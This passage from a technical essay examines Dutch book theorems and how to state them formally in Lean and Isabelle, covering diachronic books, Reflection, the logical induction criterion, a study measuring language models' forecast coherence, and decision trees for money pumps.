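`Y` is the vector of excess returns and `P` is a probability measure on an arbitrary space. `NoArbitrage` means that any position whose gain is almost surely non-negative has a gain that is almost surely zero. `IsEMM` means that `Q` is a probability measure that gives probability zero to exactly the same events as `P` and makes the mean of `Y` zero. Substituting v − p for `Y` again gives the weak-loss theorem, but only if `P` gives every state positive probability, because an "almost surely" condition ignores states to which `P` gives probability zero. If `P` gave a dry day probability zero, there would be an arbitrage against an agent with credences 0.6 and 0.4, even though the agent is coherent. A Dutch book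 argument doesn't itself involve a `P`, so it is best to take `P` to be uniform over the states.

Albanese reports a second Lean proof, `one_period_ftap`, which avoids the problem by not mentioning a measure. It is part of a module of about 200 lines and covers any finite number of states and assets. Like the finance library's proof for finitely many states, it separates a subspace of possible gains from the set of probability vectors.

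Neither theorem gives the sure-loss version directly, since both deliver strictly positive probabilities. But one can derive it from `coherentRisk_isLUB`, the theorem on coherent risk measures in *formal-mathfin*. In that theorem, the capital ρ(L) required against a loss L is the least upper bound of the expected loss over a set of probability vectors. The set consists of all vectors under which every loss that needs no capital has an expected value of at most zero.

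Let ρ(L) be the least capital that covers L in every state for someone who may also bet with the agent at the agent's prices. If the agent can't suffer a sure loss, nobody can make a guaranteed profit from it, so ρ(0) = 0, and one can check that ρ is a coherent risk measure. The set of probability vectors can't be empty, because ρ(0) would then be the least upper bound of no numbers, which isn't 0. Let q be any vector in the set. A bet at the agent's own price needs no capital, since an opposite bet cancels it, so its expected value under q is at most zero. The same is true of the opposite bet, so both expected values are zero and q gives event i probability pᵢ. Some entries of q may be zero, as the sure-loss version allows. For a new formalization, a proof using Mathlib's separation theorem is shorter.

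### Stakes and prices

In the Lean statement, stakes can be any real numbers, so the agent has to accept a bet of √2 cents. The sure-loss theorem still holds if stakes must be whole numbers of tickets. If some real stakes lose money in each of finitely many states, so do fractional stakes close enough to them, and multiplying those by a common denominator gives whole numbers.

The same argument does not work for weak losses, because rounding a stake can turn a payoff of exactly zero into a small gain. Whole-number stakes are still enough when every ticket pays $1 or nothing, since the faces of the convex hull then have equations with whole-number coefficients, but they aren't always enough with arbitrary payoffs. Suppose one bet nets (1, −1, 0) in three states and another nets (−√2, √2, −1). Taking √2 units of the first and one of the second gives (0, 0, −1), a weak loss. Whole-number stakes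 can't produce a weak loss here, because the total payoffs in the first two states are always opposites, so one of them is a gain unless both are zero. Both are zero only when the first stake is √2 times the second, and the only whole numbers in that ratio are zero and zero.

A bigger assumption is that the agent buys and sells at the same price, which most traders don't do. Suppose an agent buys rain tickets for up to 40 cents and sells them for 70 cents or more, and does the same with dry-day tickets. It pays at most 80 cents for the pair and sells it for at least $1.40, so no bookmaker can exploit it. With separate prices, an agent avoids a sure loss if and only if some probability distribution puts each event's probability between its buying price and its selling price. The proof is much the same, except that it separates the hull from a box of prices instead of a single point.

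In this example every probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6 fits, and the agent need not pick one. The requirement of a single credence in each event comes from assuming a single price, so the threat of a sure loss can't justify it. This matters in AI alignment, where people usually use Dutch books to conclude that a capable system will have precise probabilities.

### Infinitely many events

When there are infinitely many events but only finitely many bets can be made at a time, credences avoid sure loss if and only if they extend to a finitely additive probability. Finite additivity is the addition rule for any finite number of mutually exclusive events.

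The proof now needs stronger set theory. The hard half of the theorem is equivalent to the Hahn–Banach theorem, given the usual axioms without the axiom of choice. By Hahn–Banach, a linear function on part of a vector space can be extended to the whole space without breaking a bound of a certain kind. Hahn–Banach is weaker than the axiom of choice, but it implies that some sets of real numbers have no well-defined length, so nobody can prove the infinite Dutch book theorem by explicit construction alone.

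This isn't a problem for Lean users, since `Classical.choice` is one of the standard axioms. But they can't see the difference from the axiom report, because proofs of the finite theorem that go through Mathlib list `Classical.choice` too. Albanese makes this point about `one_period_ftap`, whose written proof uses a terminating algorithm and doesn't need choice.

The definition of a sure loss also becomes ambiguous. Suppose there is one state for every positive whole number n, and a gamble pays −1/n dollars in state n. It loses money in every state, but the losses get arbitrarily small. If an agent gives each state probability zero, which finite additivity permits, the gamble's expected value is zero, so the agent considers it fair at a price of zero. The theorem is then false if a sure loss means a negative payoff in every state, because this agent obeys the axioms and still suffers one.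 It is true if a sure loss means losing at least some fixed positive amount in every state. The problem doesn't arise for finitely many bets on events, which have only finitely many possible payoffs.

Countable additivity extends the addition rule to an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. A Dutch book argument can support it only if the agent has to accept infinitely many bets at once. Consider a lottery over all the positive whole numbers and an agent that thinks every number is equally likely to win. Its credence in each number has to be zero, although it is certain that some number will win. No finite set of bets at its prices guarantees it a loss. But because it prices each bet at zero, it will give away a ticket that pays $1 if a given number wins, and if it does this for every number, it is certain to lose $1.

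Howson (2008), in *De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, observes that many people think such a book settles the matter, but de Finetti did not. According to Howson, de Finetti thought that countable additivity conflicted with the proper scope of a consistency requirement. Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024) says de Finetti's reason was that countable additivity rules out a uniform distribution over the tickets in an infinite lottery.

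The same reasoning would also rule out the uniform distribution on an interval, which is countably additive and which statisticians use all the time. Someone who picks a real number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random gives each number probability zero, so they should give away a ticket on every number and lose a dollar. One way to avoid this is to assume only that agents accept bets at prices strictly in their favour. They must then sell each ticket for a positive amount. A sequence of positive amounts can add up to less than a dollar, so the book against the whole-number lottery still works, but uncountably many positive amounts always have an infinite sum, so selling a ticket on every real number no longer loses money.

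In Lean, a `Measure` is countably additive by definition, so an infinite version of the theorem that allowed only finite sets of bets but concluded that a matching `Measure` exists would be false. The lottery is a counterexample. With infinite sets of bets, a book with unlimited losses could count as breaking even, because Lean's infinite sum is 0 whenever the series fails to converge.

### Doty's Isabelle entry

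Doty's entry uses sentences instead of events. A bet offer is a sentence with its own price, so buying and selling prices may differ. A strategy has two lists of offers, `bids` and `asks`. The trader buys a $1 ticket on each sentence in `bids` and sells one on each sentence in `asks`. Listing an offer several times raises the stake, so all stakes are whole numbers.

Possibility functions, which mark sentences as true or not, serve as the states. A possibility function makes theorems of the logic true and contradictions false, respects modus ponens, and makes at least one of any sentence and its negation true. Doty adapts the idea from Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* and extends it from propositional logic to any classical logic.

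There may be infinitely many possibility functions, so we have to prove that a strategy has a worst payoff. Doty rewrites the payoff as a constant plus the income from a list of $1 tickets. That income is a whole number of dollars and never negative, so it has a smallest possible value.

The entry's example has two events, A and B, which are 1% rises in two stock indexes. Each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. Somebody sells tickets on A for $0.40 and on B for $0.50, and others offer to buy a ticket on "A and B" for $0.30 and one on "A or B" for $0.70. A trader who accepts all four offers spends $0.90 and receives $1.00. The trader then collects and pays out equal amounts, which are $2 if both events happen, $1 if only one does and $0 if neither does, and so keeps $0.10 in every case.

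One of the central theorems, `arbitrageur-correspondence`, states that a strategy makes a profit in every possible case if and only if its expected profit is positive under every probability function P. In the example, the condition is

P(A and B) + P(A or B) + 0.90 < P(A) + P(B) + 1.00.

It holds for every P because P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). A mirror-image theorem, `coherence-correspondence`, shows that a set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if its expected profit is negative under every probability function.

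Doty also connects both to MaxSAT, the problem of finding how many sentences on a list can be true together. Buying a ticket on A is like holding a dollar and paying it out if "not A" is true. The trader's profit is therefore a constant minus the number of true sentences on a list of the sentences sold and the negations of those bought. In the example the list is "not A", "not B", "A and B" and "A or B". The sales bring in 1.00, and the two tickets bought count as 2 and cost 0.90, so the constant is 1.00 + 2 − 0.90 = 2.10. Exactly two of the four sentences are true in every case, so the guaranteed profit is 2.10 − 2 = 0.10. The problem is hard in general for longer lists, which in Doty's view explains why people can't be expected to check coherence reliably by hand.

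Doty's prose and theorems differ slightly on what counts as arbitrage. One passage describes pure arbitrage as a payoff that is never negative and is positive in some outcome, but `arbitrageur-correspondence` requires a positive payoff in every outcome. Doty also suggests testing for arbitrage by setting the profit threshold in the MaxSAT theorem to zero. A threshold of zero checks only that the trader can't lose, so an empty strategy passes.

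The entry would become a Dutch book theorem if one added a function c that gives the agent's credence in each sentence and required every offer's price to equal the credence in its sentence. The converse would then take a few lines. Suppose c is a probability function and some strategy at these prices guarantees a loss. By `coherence-correspondence`, the strategy's expected profit is negative under every probability function, including c. But each bet's price equals the credence in its sentence, so each bet, and therefore the strategy, has zero expected profit under c.

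For the forward direction, the entry has a test for a losing strategy but no method for finding one. The remaining work depends on the domain of c. If c covers every sentence of the language and breaks an axiom, the five small books in the table above are enough. Each uses only single tickets, so it fits Doty's definition of a strategy without changes. If c covers only a finite list of sentences, as with the three horses, the proof needs the separation argument and then rounding to whole-number stakes. Both versions are modest projects, and the first could be a good exercise for someone learning Isabelle.

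### From a yes-or-no theorem to a measurement

The theorem only separates agents that can suffer a sure loss from those that can't, and almost any real forecaster can suffer one, so a quantitative version is more useful. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) defines the arbitrage profit of a set of forecasts as the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee when the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most one dollar. It shows that this profit equals the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest gap on any single event.

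The proof has three steps. First, the bookmaker's worst payoff over all states equals the worst expected payoff over all probability distributions, because an average can't be lower than its lowest term. Second, by the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter whether the bookmaker chooses the stakes before or after an opponent chooses the distribution. Third, a bookmaker who knows the distribution does best by putting the whole dollar on the event whose forecast differs most from its probability under that distribution, and the expected profit equals that difference. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible.

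For the credences (0.6, 0.6), the nearest coherent forecasts are (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.1. The bookmaker earns 20 cents by selling two $1 tickets. This is 10 cents per dollar staked, which matches the distance. The sure-loss theorem also follows, since the profit is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. This is a promising route for a formal proof because the bets form a finite game, in which the bookmaker picks one event and a side to take, so the finite minimax theorem in EconCSLib should apply.

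Andrews and Sarkar used the measure on 15 language models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date, and used a linear program to compute the arbitrage profit from the answers.

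In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so buying a third of a ticket on each and selling a third of a ticket on the combined range guarantees a profit of about 0.011 per dollar staked.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. Accuracy varied far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when asked about all 14 events in a single query. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made it less coherent.

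These numbers measure only how consistent a model's answers are, and Andrews and Sarkar don't claim more for them. A model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would get zero, the best possible score. Adding events to the list can only raise the score, so scores from different lists aren't comparable. The answers also may not reflect anything that should be called the model's beliefs. No model in the study accepted a bet, so the results bear on the theorem's hypothesis about credences but don't show whether an AI system would act on such prices.

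## Stating Dutch book theorems for bets made over time

An agent whose credences obey the probability axioms on both Monday and Tuesday can still lose money for certain because of how it changed them overnight. Philosophers call a Dutch book that exploits such a change diachronic. They mainly use it to defend conditionalization, the rule that an agent that learns E and nothing more should replace its credence in each proposition H with its old conditional credence, P(H and E)/P(E). According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), David Lewis proved the theorem and Paul Teller publicized the proof in 1973.

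### The Lewis–Teller book

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight, and credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow given that the barometer falls. But if it does fall, the agent will adopt credence 0.4 in rain. A bookmaker who knows this offers four trades, each at a price the agent considers fair at the time. The table shows the agent's net gain from each.

| Trade | Barometer falls, rain | Barometer falls, dry | Barometer doesn't fall |
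|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight: pay $0.30 for $1 if the barometer falls and it rains | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Tonight: pay $0.30 for $0.60 if the barometer doesn't fall | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Tonight: pay $0.10 for $0.20 if the barometer falls | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Tomorrow, if the barometer has fallen: sell a $1 rain ticket for $0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 | no trade |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

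The two 30-cent tickets together are a conditional bet. The agent pays 60 cents for a rain ticket and gets its money back if the barometer doesn't fall. If the barometer falls, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 40 cents and the agent loses 20 cents. This is only a weak loss, because the agent loses nothing if the barometer doesn't fall. The 10-cent side bet makes it a sure loss of 10 cents, whether or not the barometer falls. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the general formula, in which the agent loses P(E) times the difference between its conditional credence and the credence it will adopt. If the new credence is too high rather than too low, the bookmaker reverses every trade.

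A shorter book follows the proof in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*. The agent buys a ticket worth $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and promises to pay 40 cents if the barometer falls in return for a lower price. The price is $0.30 − 0.5 × $0.40 = $0.10. Tomorrow the agent will consider this package worthless whatever has happened. If the barometer has fallen, the agent will value the ticket at 40 cents but owe 40 cents, and otherwise the ticket will pay nothing and the agent will owe nothing. So the agent pays 10 cents tonight for a package it will give back tomorrow for nothing.

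This works because tonight's credences are not a weighted average of the sets of credences the agent might adopt tomorrow. In any such case, the separation argument from the theorem for simultaneous bets gives a package of bets whose price will drop whatever the agent learns.

### A formal statement

With finitely many states, the theorem could look like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem dutch_strategy {Ω I : Type*} [Fintype Ω] [DecidableEq I]
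    (e : Ω → I) (p : Ω → ℝ) (q : I → Ω → ℝ)
    (hp : ∀ ω, 0 ≤ p ω) (hsum : ∑ ω, p ω = 1) :
    (∃ (f : Ω → ℝ) (g : I → Ω → ℝ), ∀ ω,
      (f ω - ∑ x, p x * f x) +
        (g (e ω) ω - ∑ x, q (e ω) x * g (e ω) x) < 0) ↔
    ∃ i ω, q i ω * (∑ x with e x = i, p x) ≠
      (if e ω = i then p ω else 0) := by
  sorry
```

Here `e ω` is the evidence the agent gets in state ω, `p` gives its credences tonight, and `q i` gives the credences it will adopt after evidence i. `f` gives the payouts of everything it buys tonight, with negative numbers for what it must pay out, and `g i` does the same for trades made after evidence i. The last two lines mean that at least one new credence differs from the conditional credence.

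The table above proves that a rule other than conditionalization leads to a sure loss. The converse follows from the same averaging argument as for simultaneous bets, because a conditionalizing agent's payoffs, weighted by `p`, add up to zero. Skyrms gives another proof of the converse, which reduces the problem to simultaneous bets by showing that any payoff a bookmaker can get from a conditionalizing agent by betting on both days, he can also get by betting only on the first.

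*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* makes the stronger claim that a conditionalizing agent can't suffer even a weak loss. The post derives this from its false claim about simultaneous bets. An agent that is certain of rain is a counterexample to both claims.

The Lean statement multiplies by the probability of the evidence where a textbook would divide by it. This matters when the evidence has prior probability zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so with a ratio the agent would count as breaking the rule unless it responded to such evidence by giving every state credence zero. The theorem would then be false, because breaking the rule only on such evidence doesn't produce a sure loss. The product version lets the agent respond to such evidence in any way. The norm that *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) calls Plan Conditionalization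 makes the same exception. *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2017) covers many of the exempted cases with a more general definition of conditional probability.

### What the bookmaker knows

In the Lean statement, `g` depends only on the evidence, so the bookmaker knows no more than the agent when choosing tomorrow's trades. If `g` could depend on the state, the bookmaker could choose to sell rain tickets only before dry days. Every agent that wasn't certain of the truth would then suffer a sure loss.

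The bookmaker must also choose the strategy before the evidence arrives. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes an agent that buys a $1 ticket on a proposition for 60 cents, gets evidence that lowers its credence to 0.4, and then buys a $1 ticket against the proposition for another 60 cents. The agent has paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1 without making any mistake. But the evidence could have raised its credence instead, so nobody could have known in advance which tickets to sell it. In Lean, `∃ f g` must therefore come before `∀ ω`.

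It is harder to decide whether the bookmaker may learn from the agent's own prices. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, consider an agent with credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. The agent will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads, but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. The bookmaker buys a $1 heads ticket from the agent for 50 cents. If the agent's price is still 50 cents the next day, the coin must have landed tails, so the bookmaker sells the agent two heads tickets at that price. The agent loses 50 cents either way.

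An agent that knew its own credences could draw the same conclusion from them. Zollman and Dorst are interested in an agent that doesn't know them, and they find that the result depends on the rules of the game:

- If the agent posts prices, the bookmaker can exploit it as described.
- If the bookmaker proposes bets and can react when the agent accepts or refuses, a small test bet reveals the agent's credence, and the bookmaker can exploit it again.
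- If the bookmaker has to fix all offers in advance, exploitation is impossible.

Under the first two rules, the agent can protect itself by learning from its own prices or refusals, but then it stops ignoring its credences as soon as it acts on them. Zollman and Dorst leave open which set of rules is the right test. The Lean statement uses posted prices. A version with fixed offers would need to include the price in each gamble and have the agent accept a gamble when its expected value is not negative.

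### What the agent might learn

Lewis's theorem requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each state. Without this condition, conditionalization can lead to a sure loss. In an example adapted from Gallow, an object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and the agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/3. The agent will learn either only that the object is green or only that it is a sphere. Either way, conditionalizing raises the agent's credence in a green sphere to 1/2. The agent will therefore sell a $1 ticket on a green sphere for 33 cents today and buy it back for 50 cents tomorrow.

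One can restore the partition by including what the agent learns in each state. The agent then conditionalizes on "I have learned that the object is green". If it considers both pieces of evidence equally likely when the object is a green sphere, its credence in a green sphere stays at 1/3 and the Dutch book no longer works. But the right response to "green" now depends on what else the agent might have learned, whereas conditionalization as philosophers usually state it depends only on the old credences and the evidence received. Gallow concludes that diachronic Dutch books can't justify the usual rule.

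The Lean statement assumes the partition through its function `e`. Anyone applying the theorem has to make the states detailed enough to determine what the agent learns, and then check that the agent responds to exactly what it learned. The statement also assumes that evidence is always true. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* contains a theorem for agents that may become certain of something false.

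### Plans and actual changes of belief

The bookmaker has to know tonight whether the agent's credence in rain will be too low or too high, because this determines which side of the trades to take. If the agent has no plan and changes its mind on the spot, nobody can know this in advance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theorem therefore supports at most a norm against planning to update in a way that differs from conditionalization. It doesn't follow that an agent has to have a plan or stick to it. If an agent has a plan but might abandon it, the bookmaker can sometimes add a side bet that pays off if the agent does so.

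Lean can't enforce the restriction to plans. The formula is the same whether `q` is a policy the agent has adopted or a fact about the agent that only the bookmaker has discovered, so the restriction has to be part of the interpretation.

The philosopher David Christensen objects that even a sure loss over time need not reveal any irrationality. Suppose one member of a couple has credence 0.6 in rain and the other 0.4, and a bookmaker trades tickets that pay $1 if it rains. The bookmaker can sell a ticket to the first for 60 cents and buy an identical one from the second for 40, so the couple is sure to lose 20 cents. Nobody would call either of them irrational for disagreeing, and Christensen questions why a person should have to agree with their future self.

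The usual reply is that the couple has no common plan, whereas the agent with the barometer has a plan that already conflicts with its credences tonight. Its conditional credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.6, but it plans to have a credence of 0.4 if the barometer falls. Skyrms likewise applies coherence to present credences and the updating rule together, and thinks that looking only at the credences on two days has led to misplaced scepticism. This reply is convincing for planned updates, but it doesn't answer Christensen's objection for agents that simply change their minds.

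### Packages and foresight

For bets made at one time, the package principle (that a bundle is worth the sum of its separate bets) holds if the agent cares only about expected dollars, because expected values are additive. It can fail for other agents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but not both. The principle is implicit in the Lean statement's price formula, `∑ x, p x * f x`. To make it explicit, one can start with an arbitrary pricing function and add the principle as a hypothesis.

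Even an agent that cares only about expected dollars may reject the bundle when the trades are spread across two days. By tonight's credences, the three tickets in the table are fair, but selling a rain ticket for 40 cents after the barometer falls has an expected value of 0.5 × ($0.40 − $0.60) = −$0.10. The agent would therefore refuse a single contract offered tonight that combined all four trades. The book works only because the agent judges tomorrow's trade by tomorrow's credences.

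The philosophers Patrick Maher and Isaac Levi discussed an escape, in which an agent that foresees the whole scheme refuses the first three tickets. Skyrms replies that the bookmaker can come back tomorrow. If the barometer has fallen, the agent will sell a rain ticket for 40 cents, which by tonight's credences costs it 10 cents on average. The agent therefore expects to do no better by refusing tonight than by accepting the sure loss of 10 cents. If the bookmaker pays a tiny premium on each trade, the agent strictly prefers the sure loss, because it collects more premiums that way.

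In his reply, Skyrms assumes that the bookmaker makes tomorrow's offer even after a refusal. He argues that this is credible because a bookmaker who starts with the same credences and conditionalizes expects to gain 20 cents from the trade. But if the bookmaker stops making offers after a refusal, an agent with foresight refuses every offer and loses nothing. A theorem about such agents must therefore specify what the bookmaker does after each refusal and how the agent predicts its own choices. The Lean statement does not include refusals, so it applies to agents that honour their posted prices.

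### Reflection and expected changes of belief

A similar Dutch book works against anyone who violates Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that a present credence should match the expected future credence. The agent with the coin violates it because its present credence in heads is 0.5, but its expected future credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Reflection has implausible consequences. In William Talbott's example, a person is almost certain that they had spaghetti last night. In a year they will have forgotten, and their credence will be about 0.1 because they eat spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires them to lower their credence to about 0.1 now, but they clearly shouldn't. In Christensen's example, someone has just taken a drug that will convince them in an hour that they can fly. In both cases a bookmaker can profit from the expected change, but the person seems perfectly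 reasonable.

Conditionalization faces the same difficulty, because the theorem applies equally to bad reasoning and forgetting. If `I` in the Lean statement has only one element, the agent learns nothing, and any foreseeable change in its credences leads to a sure loss.

Philosophers have tried to separate the good Dutch books from the bad ones. Christopher Hitchcock points out that the bookmaker in the spaghetti case may need information that the agent lacks, such as a memory of the dinner. This doesn't help with the drug case, because the drug leaves the memory intact. Rachael Briggs looks at the states in which the agent loses money on the bets. An agent who plans to violate conditionalization can be offered bets that lose in every possible state. But some of the bets against a violation of Reflection are about the agent's own future credences, and the set of bets need not lose in states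 where those credences are different. Anna Mahtani argues that this test still misclassifies some cases of mere self-doubt.

Simon Huttegger accepts that every such book reveals a defect, but adds that living with a defect can be the best option in bad circumstances. This seems the most sensible reply, though accepting it means giving up the inference from "exploitable" to "irrational", which was the point of the argument. Briggs's proposal is still useful for formalization because it turns a philosophical distinction into a question about quantifiers: do the states include the agent's own credences, and does "every state" include states where those credences differ from the agent's actual ones?

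### How much an incoherent updater can lose

The theorem gives a sure loss but doesn't limit the stakes, so the loss could be any amount. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest sure loss for an agent that must stay solvent. At every moment, the agent's wealth has to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, without counting the tickets it holds.

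Let D be the total variation distance between the agent's current prediction and its expected prediction after the update, meaning the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. The largest share of the agent's wealth that a bookmaker can be certain of taking is D/(1 + D).

If the agent with the barometer conditionalizes when the barometer doesn't fall, its credence in rain tonight is 0.1 higher than the credence it expects to have tomorrow. So D is 0.1, and the agent can lose 0.1/1.1 of its wealth, about 9%. To cause this loss, the bookmaker sells the agent a $1 rain ticket tonight, buys from it a contract that pays tomorrow's price of a rain ticket, and buys the rain ticket back tomorrow at that price. The agent loses 10 cents, and it needs $1.10 to start with because it must still be able to pay out a dollar after the loss.

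No other book guarantees a larger loss. Suppose the agent starts with $1 and is sure to lose L. Every trade is fair when the agent makes it, so the loss can come only from valuing tonight's tickets differently under the two predictions. L is therefore at most D times the difference between the best and worst payoffs of those tickets. Solvency limits this difference to 1 − L. Hence L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

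Since D is at most 1, a single update can't cost the agent more than half of its wealth, but repeated mistakes can. An agent with D = 0.1 in each of ten successive updates could be left with (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, of its original wealth.

The result depends on which event the agent is predicting. Suppose an agent's conditional credence in rain is 0.6 if the barometer falls and 0.4 if it doesn't, but it plans to adopt 0.4 if the barometer falls and 0.6 if it doesn't. Its expected credence in rain is 0.5 both before and after, so D is zero for rain alone. The Lewis–Teller book still guarantees a loss because it includes a ticket on the combination of rain and a falling barometer. For predictions about the weather and the barometer together, D is 0.2. A quantitative version of Lewis's theorem should therefore include the evidence in what the agent predicts.

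Reason and colleagues are mainly interested in machine-learning models that choose which data to collect next. Most such models don't update by exact conditionalization. Three standard formulas for the value of new data agree for coherent models, but led to different choices under every approximate model in the study. Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", and they found that how much the difference mattered depended mostly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

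### Infinitely many bets and two formal models

With infinitely many bets, even a coherent agent can lose money with probability one. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in heads on every toss of a fair coin. A bookmaker bets $1 on heads and doubles the stake after each tails. When heads first comes up, the bookmaker is $1 ahead, and the probability that heads never comes up is zero. A theorem that allowed this strategy and ignored outcomes of probability zero would wrongly count the agent as incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case by Vann McGee, in which an agent with unbounded utilities accepts an infinite series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.

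One can exclude the doubling strategy by limiting either the number of bets or the bookmaker's debts. The multi-period theorem in *formal-mathfin*, `ftap_discrete`, limits the number of bets. It covers one asset, a finite number of trading dates, and finitely many states with positive probability. Under these conditions, there is no arbitrage if and only if some strictly positive probabilities make the price a martingale, meaning that the expected next price always equals the current one. Traders can use only past information. Without this restriction the theorem would be false, since a trader who could foresee a fair coin toss would have an arbitrage even though the price was a martingale.

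If the price is an agent's credence in rain, the martingale condition resembles Reflection, except that it only has to hold under some probabilities, which needn't be the agent's. Suppose the agent with the barometer has credence 0.8 in rain conditional on the barometer not falling. Its credence in rain is 0.7 tonight, and tomorrow it will be 0.4 if the barometer falls and 0.8 if it doesn't. This is a martingale if the barometer falls with probability 0.25, so a bookmaker who trades only rain tickets has no arbitrage. The agent's own probability that the barometer falls is 0.5, and to exploit the difference the bookmaker has to trade barometer tickets too, which makes two assets. The theorem can be used to show the arbitrage with one asset if that asset is the package whose price falls from 10 cents to nothing, but somebody has to find the package first. Lewis's theorem is therefore not a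 special case of `ftap_discrete`, and the Lean statement above is probably easier to prove directly.

The logical induction criterion, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in *Logical Induction* (2016), limits the bookmaker's debts instead. It applies to agents that assign credences to mathematical sentences before they can work out which are true. Each day the agent posts prices for sentences, and a separate process slowly proves theorems. The bookmaker is a trader, an efficient algorithm that decides each day what to buy and sell, in amounts that vary continuously with the prices. The trader's holdings are valued each day under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the agent if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. An agent satisfies the criterion if no such trader exploits it.

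| | `ftap_discrete` | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Finitely many dates | Infinitely many days |
| Traded | One asset | Tickets on logical sentences |
| Strategies | Any that use only past information | Efficiently computable and continuous in the prices |
| Ruled out | Any chance of a gain with no risk of loss | Unlimited gains with limited losses |
| Result | Probabilities that make the price a martingale | Prices that converge to coherent probabilities |

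The criterion allows ordinary Dutch books as long as the trader's total profit is limited. If an agent prices both a sentence and its negation at 60 cents on one day, a trader can make a sure profit of 20 cents without the agent violating the criterion. But if the agent makes the same mistake every day, the profits add up without limit and the agent violates it. The criterion is deliberately this tolerant because avoiding every Dutch book would require an agent to recognize all logical truths at once. However, it therefore guarantees nothing about the agent's prices on any particular day.

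## Modelling choices over time: decision trees and choice rules

Whether an agent accepts a first offer can depend on how it expects to respond to later ones. The Dutch books for bets made over time avoided this problem because their agent never refuses a trade, but an agent in a money pump may refuse one. A decision tree specifies which offers follow each refusal, and a choice rule specifies how the agent chooses among them.

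### Decision trees and plans

The usual formal definition goes back to a 1988 paper by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, refines it. A finite decision tree has four kinds of nodes:

- At a decision node, the agent picks the next node.
- At a chance node, a lottery with known probabilities picks it.
- At an event node, the true state of the world picks it, and the branches divide up the states that are still possible.
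- A terminal node has no successor and carries a consequence.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023), an essay on agents with preferential gaps, uses a modified version of the 1988 definition that merges chance and event nodes into "natural nodes". The agent has credences about how these nodes turn out.

Hammond requires every probability at a chance node to be strictly positive. Suppose a plan included a choice between X and Y that would be reached with probability zero. Picking X or Y would not change the prospect of the whole plan, so a rule based only on whole prospects would permit both. If the rule must also permit the same choices when the agent faces X and Y outside the plan, it permits everything.

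Copying the definition into Lean word for word would cause a different problem. Hammond defines a tree as a directed graph without cycles in which exactly one node, the root, has no predecessor. This lets two branches meet again at a later node. Backward induction is unaffected because it uses only what follows a node, but a resolute agent's choice can depend on the path it took to the node, and a node where branches meet doesn't determine that path.

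It is easier to build trees recursively, as Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, do on paper. They join smaller trees at a decision node or a chance node to make a larger one. In Lean, with two branches at each node:

```lean
inductive Tree (Z : Type) where
  | outcome (z : Z)
  | choice (accept decline : Tree Z)
  | chance (p : ℚ) (hp : 0 < p ∧ p < 1) (left right : Tree Z)

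inductive Contract where
  | A | Aminus | B | C

def standardPump : Tree Contract :=
  .choice (.choice (.choice (.outcome .Aminus) (.outcome .B)) (.outcome .C))
    (.outcome .A)
```

Branches of such a tree can't rejoin, and `hp` excludes zero probabilities. `standardPump` is what Gustafsson calls the Standard Money Pump, in which the dean makes three offers and charges only for the last. Declining the first offer leaves the professor with A, declining the second leaves C, and the third is a choice between A⁻ and B. Event nodes would also require the set of states still possible at each node.

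A plan has two common definitions. In game theory, a strategy usually specifies a choice at every node, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies for the Standard Money Pump. In *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish paper on agents with foresight, Rabinowicz (1995) requires a choice only at the nodes that the plan itself allows the agent to reach. This gives four plans, one for each contract the professor could end up with.

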